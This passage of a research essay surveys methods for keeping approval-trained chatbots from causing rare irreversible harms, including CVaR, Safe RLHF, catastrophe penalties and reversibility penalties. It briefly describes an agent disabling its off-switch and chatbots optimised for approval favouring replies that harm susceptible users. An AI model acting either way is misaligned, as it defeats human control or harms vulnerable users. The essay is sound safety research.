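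However, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions showed more attachment, feeling sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, there was one additional person whose sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment fell. The estimate was one additional person for every 11 when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

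In their survey answers, 23% of all participants showed this pattern. It is not a diagnosis, but it suggests how return visits could stay high after enjoyment has faded. However, the most intensely relationship-seeking version was less popular than a moderate one, so optimising for approval would not push this trait to its extreme.

The trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is more reassuring. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They compared text, a neutral voice and a more emotionally engaging voice, combined with three kinds of conversation. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. But for the same time spent each day, users of the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less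 dependent on the chatbot than text users.

Higher engagement does not always come with worse wellbeing. The trial adjusted for how long people talked, which could hide some harm, because the engaging voice itself led people to talk for longer and the voices' advantages faded among heavy users. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, nevertheless reports no worse outcomes overall with the engaging voice. The trial found only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness, and because every participant used a chatbot, it cannot show whether using one was good or bad for people.

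According to the summary, strongly emotional use was limited to a small group even among heavy users of voice mode, and platform averages may not reveal its effects. Longer studies can also miss such people when participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship with lower wellbeing, but only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted statistically for dropout, but this cannot show what happened to any particular person who left.

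Optimising for approval would be less risky if people ignored the advice they liked. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that the trial found no discernible lasting benefit to wellbeing. However, *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. A chatbot trained for approval might learn to give better-sounding reasons, but the experiment did not test this.

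### From small average effects to irreversible ones

None of these trials measured an irreversible outcome, and all were far too small to do so. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, we would expect about 0.016 suicides during Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. The researchers also monitored participants for their safety, as responsible researchers would in any such study.

Finding no average effect on wellbeing does not rule out an effect on the worst cases. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the confidence interval for emotional health ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and 10 people in every 100,000 are distressed enough to reach a crisis. The trial is then compatible with about 22% more people reaching a crisis, if everyone became 0.05 standard deviations more distressed, or about 18% fewer, if everyone improved by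 the same amount.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that everyone shifts equally. A chatbot might instead upset people who were otherwise fine and leave those near a crisis unaffected, or do the reverse. On present evidence, approval probably favours some replies that are bad for susceptible users, but it is unknown whether training on approval increases suicides, lost savings or broken marriages.

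A company could test part of this without putting anyone at additional risk. Clinicians could review pairs of replies from side-by-side comparisons like those OpenAI has reportedly run, looking only at conversations with signs of suicidal thinking, and judge which reply was more dangerous without knowing which one the user had picked. If such signs appeared in 0.05% of the messages, as OpenAI estimated for ordinary use, a million comparisons would supply about 500 pairs, enough to reliably detect whether users chose the more dangerous reply 56% of the time instead of half.

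## Objectives that give rare harms more weight

Developers can score a chatbot by its worst results, cap the harm it may do, or subtract a large amount from its score for every catastrophe they expect it to cause, instead of maximising the average of an engagement signal.

Suppose a company has to choose between two policies. Policy A gives 1 point of benefit to every user except 1 in 10,000, who loses 1,000 points. Policy B gives everyone 0.85. The average for A is

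0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.90,

so a company that maximises the average chooses A.

That choice is defensible if a loss of 1,000 points reflects the full severity of the harm. For every 10,000 users, A then produces about 8,999 points and B only 8,500, and the average gives the harm its proportional weight. Someone might still prefer B because under A one person bears the whole loss and cannot recover from it, while under B the others each give up only 0.15 points. Departing from an average that fully counts the harm is therefore partly an ethical decision.

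### Averaging over the worst cases

The best-known risk measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average result over the worst share α of cases. The usual definition is

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the threshold that marks off the worst share α. This formula goes wrong when many results tie at the threshold, as they do under policy A, where almost everyone gets exactly 1 point. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a version that handles ties:

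CVaR_α(R) = the largest value, over all η, of η − E[max(η − R, 0)] / α.

For policy A and the worst 1 in 1,000 users, the best η is 1. Only the harmed users fall below it, by 1,001 points each, so the CVaR is 1 − 0.0001 × 1,001 / 0.001 = −99.1. This is the average over the worst ten of 10,000 users, one who loses 1,000 and nine who gain 1. Policy B scores 0.85, and it beats policy A for any α below about two-thirds.

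This calculation assumes that the company knows about the loss. If the harmed user sends no feedback and the company records a 0, the ranking changes.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.85 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 1,000 | −99.1 | 0.85 | B |
| Average, harmed user recorded as 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | A |
| CVaR, harmed user recorded as 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | A |

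A risk measure can give more weight to a harm only if someone has observed or predicted it. CVaR would be useless if applied directly to return visits. Far more than 1 in 1,000 users try a chatbot once and never come back, so they all have a score of 0. The average for the worst 1 in 1,000 would therefore be 0 for every version of the chatbot, no matter how many of those users had died.

CVaR doesn't remove the need for a realistic penalty either. It can multiply the weight of a single bad case by at most 1/α, which is 1,000 here (*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, 2026). But a company that deducts 28 points for a death underweights it by a factor of about 150,000.

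### Training on the worst cases

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to train a policy on this measure when the policy itself influences which results occur. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, sorts them by return and keeps the worst share α. It then changes the policy in the direction

E[(R − q_α) × ∇log P(episode) | R ≤ q_α].

The gradient ∇log P points towards policies that make the episode more likely. Because R − q_α is negative for episodes below the threshold, training makes those episodes less likely, and it pushes hardest against the worst ones. The estimate becomes very noisy when α is close to 0, since only a few episodes count. For example, the worst 1 in 1,000 of a batch of 400 conversations is less than one conversation.

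*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a second problem, called blindness to success. In one test, an agent had to cross a maze by either a long, safe path or a short one past a guard, who was present 20% of the time and could demand a large payment. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the safe path in up to half of the episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. Most of the worst episodes ended with the same score of −32, and these tied scores gave the algorithm no direction in which to improve.

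Their remedy trains on all episodes at first and gradually narrows to the worst ones, while a separate sampler makes dangerous conditions more common. It was tested in a driving simulation where the car ahead braked hard in 0.2% of its moves. The method cut the average penalty over the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the alternatives, mainly because the trained car kept a safer distance. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which a chatbot developer has when choosing prompts or simulated users.

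*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied the gradual narrowing to language models. One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, even if the opening was scathing. On the most negative openings, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average sentiment score of a small model, GPT-2, from −2.61 to −1.16, and the risk-averse version raised it to −0.44. The text became slightly less fluent by a standard measure. A larger model with 6 billion parameters also improved, from −1.51 to −1.11, though the team ran that test only once.

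These results show that the method can work, but on a far easier problem than preventing rare irreversible harms. Chaudhary and colleagues compared settings that used the worst 20% to 40% of results, and a classifier could score every reply immediately. Liu and colleagues trained a single model that developers can set to different values of α after training. On a safety benchmark, it scored 8.54 over the worst 20% of replies, close to the 8.58 of a model trained for that level and well above the 5.57 of one trained on the worst 90%. But they trained only on levels between 10% and 90%, and they note that no field has a generally accepted procedure for choosing α.

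Their objective also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This helps if a chatbot occasionally gives a terrible reply to an ordinary question, but not if the harm comes from a rare kind of conversation. Suppose the harmed user under policy A is the only one who writes a certain message, and every reply A might give to it does the same damage. The CVaR is then −1,000 for that prompt and 1 for each of the other 9,999. The average over prompts is 0.90 again, so the objective still selects A. To protect users in crisis, a developer would have to rank results across conversations, as Chaudhary and colleagues did.

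### Caps on harm

A constraint keeps average reward as the objective but limits how much harm the chatbot may do to earn it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method for language models in *Safe RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, which gives harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

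Ideally, every reply would have a cost of at most 0. Standard training cannot guarantee this for all possible replies, so the team capped the average instead:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the cap stricter. To solve this, they used a Lagrangian, which turns the cap into an adjustable penalty:

E[reward] − λ × (E[cost] + d).

The multiplier λ rises during training while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety, and those in between did worse than the multiplier.

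The final rate is still about 1 harmful reply in 41, although many of the prompts were written to provoke harm. The method also covered only single replies, but many of the cases that worry clinicians develop over long conversations.

Another weakness of capping an average, which Chaudhary and colleagues point out, is that very safe replies can offset dangerous ones. If each harmless reply under policy A has a harm score of −1 and the catastrophic one has a score of 1,000, the average is about −0.90, and A passes a cap of 0. Giving harmless replies a score of 0 removes the offset. A's expected harm is then 0.1, so a cap of 0.05 rules out using A for all users at once.

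The company could still give A to half its users and B to the rest. In that case λ settles at about 1.5, the value at which the two policies tie:

(0.9999 − 0.85) / 0.1 ≈ 1.5.

The cap therefore makes each point of harm count as much as 1.5 points of benefit. A company that chooses a cap without working out this ratio may not realise how much weight it has given to harm.

A cap can also apply to the probability of harm. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, policy A fails. This kind of cap doesn't account for severity, so a developer would need separate limits for deaths and for smaller losses. The developer would also need about 300,000 test conversations with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

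Several successors to Safe RLHF tighten the cap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the original gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs by requiring that the new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. If B is the reference, A fails because it has some chance of losing 1,000 points, while B has none. But if A is the reference, a new policy can pass while harming 1 user in 10,000, as A does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model writes each reply, without changing the model itself.

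None of these changes makes costs proportional to real harm. The cost model in Safe RLHF learns partly from comparisons, so the gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters call one reply worse. If they judged fatal advice worse than a mild insult 9,999 times in 10,000, the comparisons would imply a gap of only 9.2 points. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that costs stay within fixed limits. Someone has to specify separately that a death is millions of times worse than an insult.

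### A price for each catastrophe

An explicit penalty supplies it directly. If r is the ordinary reward for a reply, p the predicted probability that the reply leads to a catastrophe, and K the cost of that catastrophe, then training maximises the average of

r − K × p.

In the two-policy example, A scores 0.9999 − 0.0001 × K. A still scores higher than B when K is 1,000. B scores higher once K exceeds about 1,500, which matches the value of K implied by the cap.

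*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes how a company might choose such a number. Suppose a maker of self-driving cars decides that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles driven without fault. K is then the benefit of 100 million miles, and the car should stay off the road if it causes more than one accident over that distance.

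At the government prices used earlier, a death counts as much as about 4.2 million chatbot visits, and a $50,000 loss as much as about 14,800. A developer could raise the first figure to include the family's loss. It could also add the value of keeping options open, but only where waiting would have given the user useful information.

With K at 4.2 million points, a reply that raises the user's chance of dying by one in a million loses 4.2 points, more than the value of four return visits. A thumbs-up could no longer offset a noticeable increase in danger. Dai and colleagues' large fixed weights multiplied scores from a cost model, whereas K multiplies a probability of death, so their results don't necessarily count against this penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also favours a fixed penalty over an adjustable multiplier. The difficulty with this approach is estimating p, the probability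 of death.

### Finding the missing failures

A developer needs examples of failures to estimate p, but ordinary testing produces hardly any. Uesato and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes, so a long test could easily record no falls.

They trained a second model to predict failures from data on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. They then drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33, and in a driving simulation from 1,000 to 5. The predictions also helped them estimate how often failures happen, with the kind of reweighting that Frank and colleagues used for simulated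 rare events.

This relies on old and new versions failing in similar ways. A chatbot developer's records of earlier models encouraging delusions would help it find similar replies in a new model, but less so if the new model had learned a subtler way of pleasing the same users.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate risks that a test is too small to show. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces a specific harmful reply, even if that probability is tiny. They found that the highest of these probabilities, p, grows with the number of prompts, and that −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor for each tenfold increase in prompts.

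In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, a developer who has never seen a harmful reply can estimate that the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

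Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But their method uses only the ten highest values in the test, so a few unusual prompts can shift the forecast. It also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, though people may start using a chatbot in new ways.

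Measuring these tiny probabilities used to take thousands of replies per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer. It alters the model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful replies more often, then reweights the replies to match the original model. With 500 replies, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

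Their results also show that testing one reply per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with safety training, answered 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when the researchers took its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test of one phrasing is a poor guide to how the model will respond to a user who words the request differently.

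According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how common certain behaviours are by simulating real use, but the estimates are less precise for very rare events. The paper's method only requires sending prompts and reading replies, so outside researchers could use it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples bad replies more often during training, so that the model has more failures to learn from. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that forecasts may still underestimate the worst case after safety training has lowered every risk score by the same factor. It therefore trains models so that the forecasts become more accurate.

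Automated searches find only the harms their graders can detect. A grader can easily spot instructions for making chlorine gas, but may miss a warm, reasonable-sounding reply that persuades someone to stop taking lithium. Clinicians can write such cases and rank the possible replies. The developer then has to choose how often to train on these cases. If crisis conversations make up 0.05% of real messages but 10% of the training data, each counts 200 times as much as it would at its real frequency. The developer may want this, but the weight then comes from both the data mix and K, and the developer can easily count the same concern twice.

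### A bad reply is not a bad outcome

These methods find or count bad replies, but setting a penalty requires knowing the probability that a reply leads to harm. Clinicians or other experts would have to estimate that probability.

A rough estimate of the risk is enough to decide whether training should discourage the worst replies. Suppose experts agree only that encouraging a suicidal person to keep their plan secret causes a death between once in 1,000 times and once in 100,000. The penalty is then between 4,200 and 42 points. Even 42 is more than the chatbot can earn from a user returning every day for 28 days, so training should avoid the reply. The decision is harder for slightly flattering replies. If the estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the penalty is between 42 points and 0.42, and the decision may depend on which expert the company believes.

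Penalising bad replies also teaches a chatbot to refuse. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can count as safe without being helpful. It may even be unsafe for someone in danger, since Morrin and colleagues suspect that an abrupt refusal can do harm.

A penalty based on what happens to the user can take this into account. Suppose, for illustration, that a distressed person's risk of suicide over the next year is 20 in 100,000 after an encouraging reply, 15 after a curt refusal and 10 after a supportive reply that suggests whom to call. At 4.2 million points per death, the penalties are 840, 630 and 420. A rater who only checks for harmful content would pass both the refusal and the supportive reply, but the refusal's penalty is 210 points higher. Comparisons between versions of the chatbot also have to count deaths among people who stop using it, because a company that counts only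 deaths among active users can improve its figures by driving away people at risk.

### Small errors in small probabilities

Estimates of rare harm remain unstable even when the company sees every outcome. If it tries policy A on 10,000 users, it should expect one catastrophe, but there is a 37% chance that none occurs. If none occurs, the estimated CVaR over the worst 1 in 1,000 is 1, and A looks perfect. The estimate is about −99 with one catastrophe and about −199 with two. With a million users, it would usually fall within about 10 points of the true −99.1, but about 100 people would have suffered the loss.

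CVaR also magnifies false reports. If 1 in 100,000 users of policy B wrongly appears to have lost 1,000 points, B's average falls by 0.01, but its CVaR falls from 0.85 to about −9.2. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* proposes giving less weight to suspect feedback, but a real catastrophe may look just as suspicious as a false report.

Predicting the risk of each reply avoids waiting for casualties, but a large K magnifies prediction errors. Suppose a predictor puts the risk of death at 2 in a million for a recipe that mentions a sharp knife and 1 in a million for one that doesn't. The difference may be noise, but at 4.2 million points per death it changes the score by 4.2 points. That is far more than any difference in how useful the recipes are, so training would shape ordinary replies around the predictor's errors.

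A developer could ignore predicted risks below some floor, such as 1 in 100,000. This would avoid penalizing the recipes, but it would also remove a penalty of up to 42 points from a reply just below the floor. A billion such replies could cause nearly 10,000 deaths with no penalty. A lower floor would penalize more of the dangerous replies, but also more harmless ones because of prediction errors. Only a better predictor can reduce both kinds of mistake.

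For conversations with clear signs of danger, developers could use clinicians' rankings instead of estimating these tiny probabilities. Clinicians would rank refusals alongside other replies. Training would reward the reply they consider safest for the user, and use users' approval only to choose between replies ranked equally. Clinicians would still have to judge which replies are safer, though not how many deaths each one causes, and the developer would have to recognise which conversations are dangerous.

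## Objectives and rules that favour reversible choices

Assigning a penalty to each catastrophe works only if someone can name the catastrophe and estimate how likely a reply is to cause it. Some researchers have tried to avoid that step by penalising an agent for closing off options, whatever those options are. They reason that a mistake matters less if someone can still correct it. They developed these methods for robots and simulated agents, so the methods need some adapting for chatbots.

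### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two irreversible actions. A robot crossing a room may break a vase that it could have walked around, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty instead:

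reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

The simplest choice for d is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum with the first broken vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability looks at every possible state s and takes the average loss:

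d = average over s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0),

where R(x, s) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 if it can never get there.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent every permanent change, including changes made by other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Krakovna and colleagues also tried comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase was broken in the baseline.

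The version that avoided both faults compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. Combined with relative reachability, it did well in the restaurant and vase tests, and in one where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. These tests used tiny grids, and the exact method has to compute reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger.

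### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by goals instead of states. They give the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them:

reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(doing nothing).

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still get if it pursued auxiliary goal i from then on. Suppose there are two such goals, with Q values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. If pushing a crate into a corner lowers the first value to 4 and leaves the second unchanged, the penalty is λ × 6/16. Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.25 points.

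The main finding is that the auxiliary goals can be random. Agents given only five randomly generated goals, none of them about crates, avoided trapping the crate. An action that ruins one plan tends to ruin many others, so protecting arbitrary goals also protects the one the designer forgot to specify. The full method behaved as intended in all five test worlds, whereas an ordinary learning agent did so in two.

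The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can do. The method also makes agents passive. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to pursue anything else. When λ was above 1, the penalty for this loss exceeded the reward, so the agent never finished its task.

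*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. With a chatbot, such outcomes would be hard to detect, which is the missing feedback problem again.

### Learning what cannot be undone

Both penalties need a model of which states lead where. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Grinsztajn and colleagues, describes a way to learn reversibility from experience alone. A neural network receives two events from the same run in random order and learns to predict which came first. It cannot do better than chance when an agent moves back and forth across a room, but it becomes confident when a whole vase always comes before a broken one. The agent treats a step with such a predictable order as probably irreversible, and can then be penalised for taking it or blocked from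 doing so. In simple tasks, the blocking version learned never to fail and caused no side effects, even without access to the reward.

*Learning to Undo* criticises this approach because its network compares only events within a fixed time window, so it can miss slow ways to undo an action. The paper also criticises the use of a single threshold to decide which actions to block in every situation.

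Conversation logs have a similar order. People write that they are thinking of resigning before they write that they have resigned, and a network could learn this order from millions of chats. But people also ask what to wear to a wedding before they report that it was lovely. The order suggests that an event can't be undone, but it doesn't show whether anyone would want to undo it. Someone who dies after a conversation writes no later message, so the network has no pair of events from which to learn about the most serious irreversible step.

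### Asking a mentor

An agent that cannot tell whether a step is safe could ask someone who can. *When to Ask for Help* combines this with an estimate of reversibility. Its robot calls for a person when a trained classifier classifies it as stuck. The robot therefore asks after the mistake, but it would have to ask beforehand to prevent harms that nobody can repair.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when that is possible. Learning theory usually requires only that an agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by this standard, which is fine for film recommendations but not if each mistake is fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore consider the chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe:

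regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding it).

They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help at a rate falling towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where an answer about one region reveals nothing about the others. The agent asks too few questions to cover them all and has to guess in the rest.

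The second result is positive, provided that the mentor's rule is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate rules and queries the mentor at random times to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too unlike any in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Both the regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero as T grows.

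They go to zero slowly if situations are complicated. When n numbers describe a situation, the main term in the upper limit on questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions for n = 1, about 720,000 for n = 10 and 966,000 for n = 100. For n = 100, T would have to reach about 10¹²¹ before the limit fell to half the steps. A practical system might ask much less often than these limits allow, but a user's life takes more than a hundred numbers to describe.

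A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the guarantee to agents that must earn a reward while avoiding traps, in a single run with no resets. It also considers minimising total irreversible damage instead of the chance of one catastrophe. This objective suits a chatbot better, because the chatbot keeps talking to other users after one has been irreversibly harmed.

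### When the state is someone's life

A chatbot acts by writing, and the state that matters is the user's situation, which the chatbot never observes directly. In the original methods, the penalty protects the agent's own options. If a developer copied Turner and colleagues' formula unchanged, the penalty would be large for any reply that led the user to end the conversation, since the chatbot can pursue nothing after that. The penalty would then act as another engagement signal. The developer has to measure what the user can still do instead, and should probably count only losses, because otherwise the chatbot would be penalised for helping someone gain a qualification.

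Doing nothing is also hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. A driver who does nothing crashes at once, so comparing the driver's actions with inaction excuses almost any other damage. Similarly, a user may already be about to act, and silence or a refusal would not stop them.

The guarantee for asking a mentor assumes that what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Two users may write almost the same excited message about leaving their jobs, one after a year of planning and the other after four nights without sleep. The safe replies to them may be very different. The assumption could still hold for a fuller description of the two users, but the chatbot has only the text.

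### Resigning tonight

Suppose a user writes at midnight that they have never felt so clear-headed. They plan to resign before morning and put their savings into a new venture, and they want help with the resignation letter. The chatbot could encourage them and write it, or decline to help. It could also draft the letter, ask how long they have been considering this, and suggest waiting a week to send it and having someone they trust look at the figures first.

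All the numbers here are invented. If the chatbot sent no reply, half of these users would act tonight. Acting tonight is equally likely to leave them $100,000 better off or $80,000 worse off. We measure lost options using four situations and the chance that the user could still reach each one within a year.

| Situation | If the user waits | If the user acts tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Back in, or still in, the present job | 1.0 | 0.2 |
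| A comparable job elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Six months' living costs in the bank | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Running the venture | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average loss from acting tonight is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0) / 4 = 0.45. Compared with no reply, encouragement raises the share of users who act from 50% to 70%, which raises the average loss per user by 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09.

| | Encourage | Decline | Draft and suggest a week |
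|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 85% | 20% | 60% |
| Users who act tonight | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Expected benefit, if those who wait drop the idea | $7,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected benefit, if those who wait look into it | $14,500 | $17,500 | $22,000 |
| Loss of options compared with no reply | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Approval favours encouragement, and so does a simple estimate of expected benefit, because acting is worth $10,000 on average and dropping the idea is worth nothing. But the expected-benefit ranking reverses if the venture's chance of success is below 44% instead of the assumed 50%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely from a midnight message.

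The fourth row assumes that waiting a week costs $5,000 but reveals half of the ventures that would fail. Waiting is then worth $25,000 on average. The difference is quasi-option value, and it makes the third reply best. This ranking is much less sensitive to the chance of success, since waiting beats both acting tonight and dropping the idea whenever that chance is between about 32% and 87%.

A developer who can estimate all this doesn't need a separate reversibility term, but one with only approval data does. If the chatbot maximises approval minus β times the loss of options, it stops choosing encouragement once β exceeds (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.09, or about 2.8. It then chooses the draft over the refusal, because neither carries a penalty and the draft has higher approval.

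The penalty gives the third reply no credit for cutting the share of users who act from 50% to 20%, because the reply only preserves options compared with silence. A developer could give that credit by comparing every reply with the user's present situation, but agents using that baseline took sushi off the belt. It would reward the chatbot for preventing any resignation, even one the user had planned for a year.

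The calculation can also penalise delay. If the offer to join the venture expires at midnight, waiting reduces the chance of running the venture from 0.9 to 0, and the third reply's loss of options rises from 0 to about 0.07.

### What a chatbot can tell from text

To use such a term, a developer has to estimate the user's state of mind and circumstances, how each reply affects what they do, and how easily they could recover.

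A user's state of mind is hard to judge because elation is a normal response to a good idea as well as a symptom of mania. Suppose 1 in 20 people who write such a message are in a manic episode, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. About seven in ten of the people it flags are then not manic. The reply has to suit them too, which is a reason to draft the letter and not treat the user as a patient.

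A longer conversation history helps a model recognize risk. OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that it had updated ChatGPT to notice risk that emerges over time through subtle cues. But according to the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, a conversation can become too long for the model to process. The system then cuts part of it, which could include a user's remark from weeks ago about not sleeping.

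The chatbot can ask about facts such as whether the user has a visa tied to the job or children to support. Each takes one question to find out, and the answer changes the reachability estimates a good deal. Answers about state of mind are less reliable, since someone in a manic episode may sincerely say they have never been more certain.

The weakest estimate is probably how much a reply affects the user's decision. The 70%, 50% and 20% in the example are guesses. Asking users follow-up questions could replace these guesses with data for resignations, but not for suicides.

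### What developers have written down

Developers have so far published rules of behaviour rather than reachability penalties, and the rules differ according to whether the model or the user takes the irreversible action. A chatbot with access to the user's email might send a resignation letter itself, or it might draft one that the user then decides to send. The first case is much easier to control, because the developer's software can detect the action before it happens, hold it and ask for confirmation.

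Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should take extra care with tool uses whose effects are "difficult or impossible to reverse", such as sending an email or deleting a file. If two of the spec's highest-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, work across a user's connected apps. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

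OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two editions in the blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and points out that OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. Under a new highest-level rule, the model must treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

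In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons. OpenAI said it would soon introduce this behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions. Later that month, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it acknowledged that people were bringing deeply personal decisions to the chatbot.

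In passages Mowshowitz quotes, the 2026 edition warns against optimising for immediate approval and gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency, one of the document's five values, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

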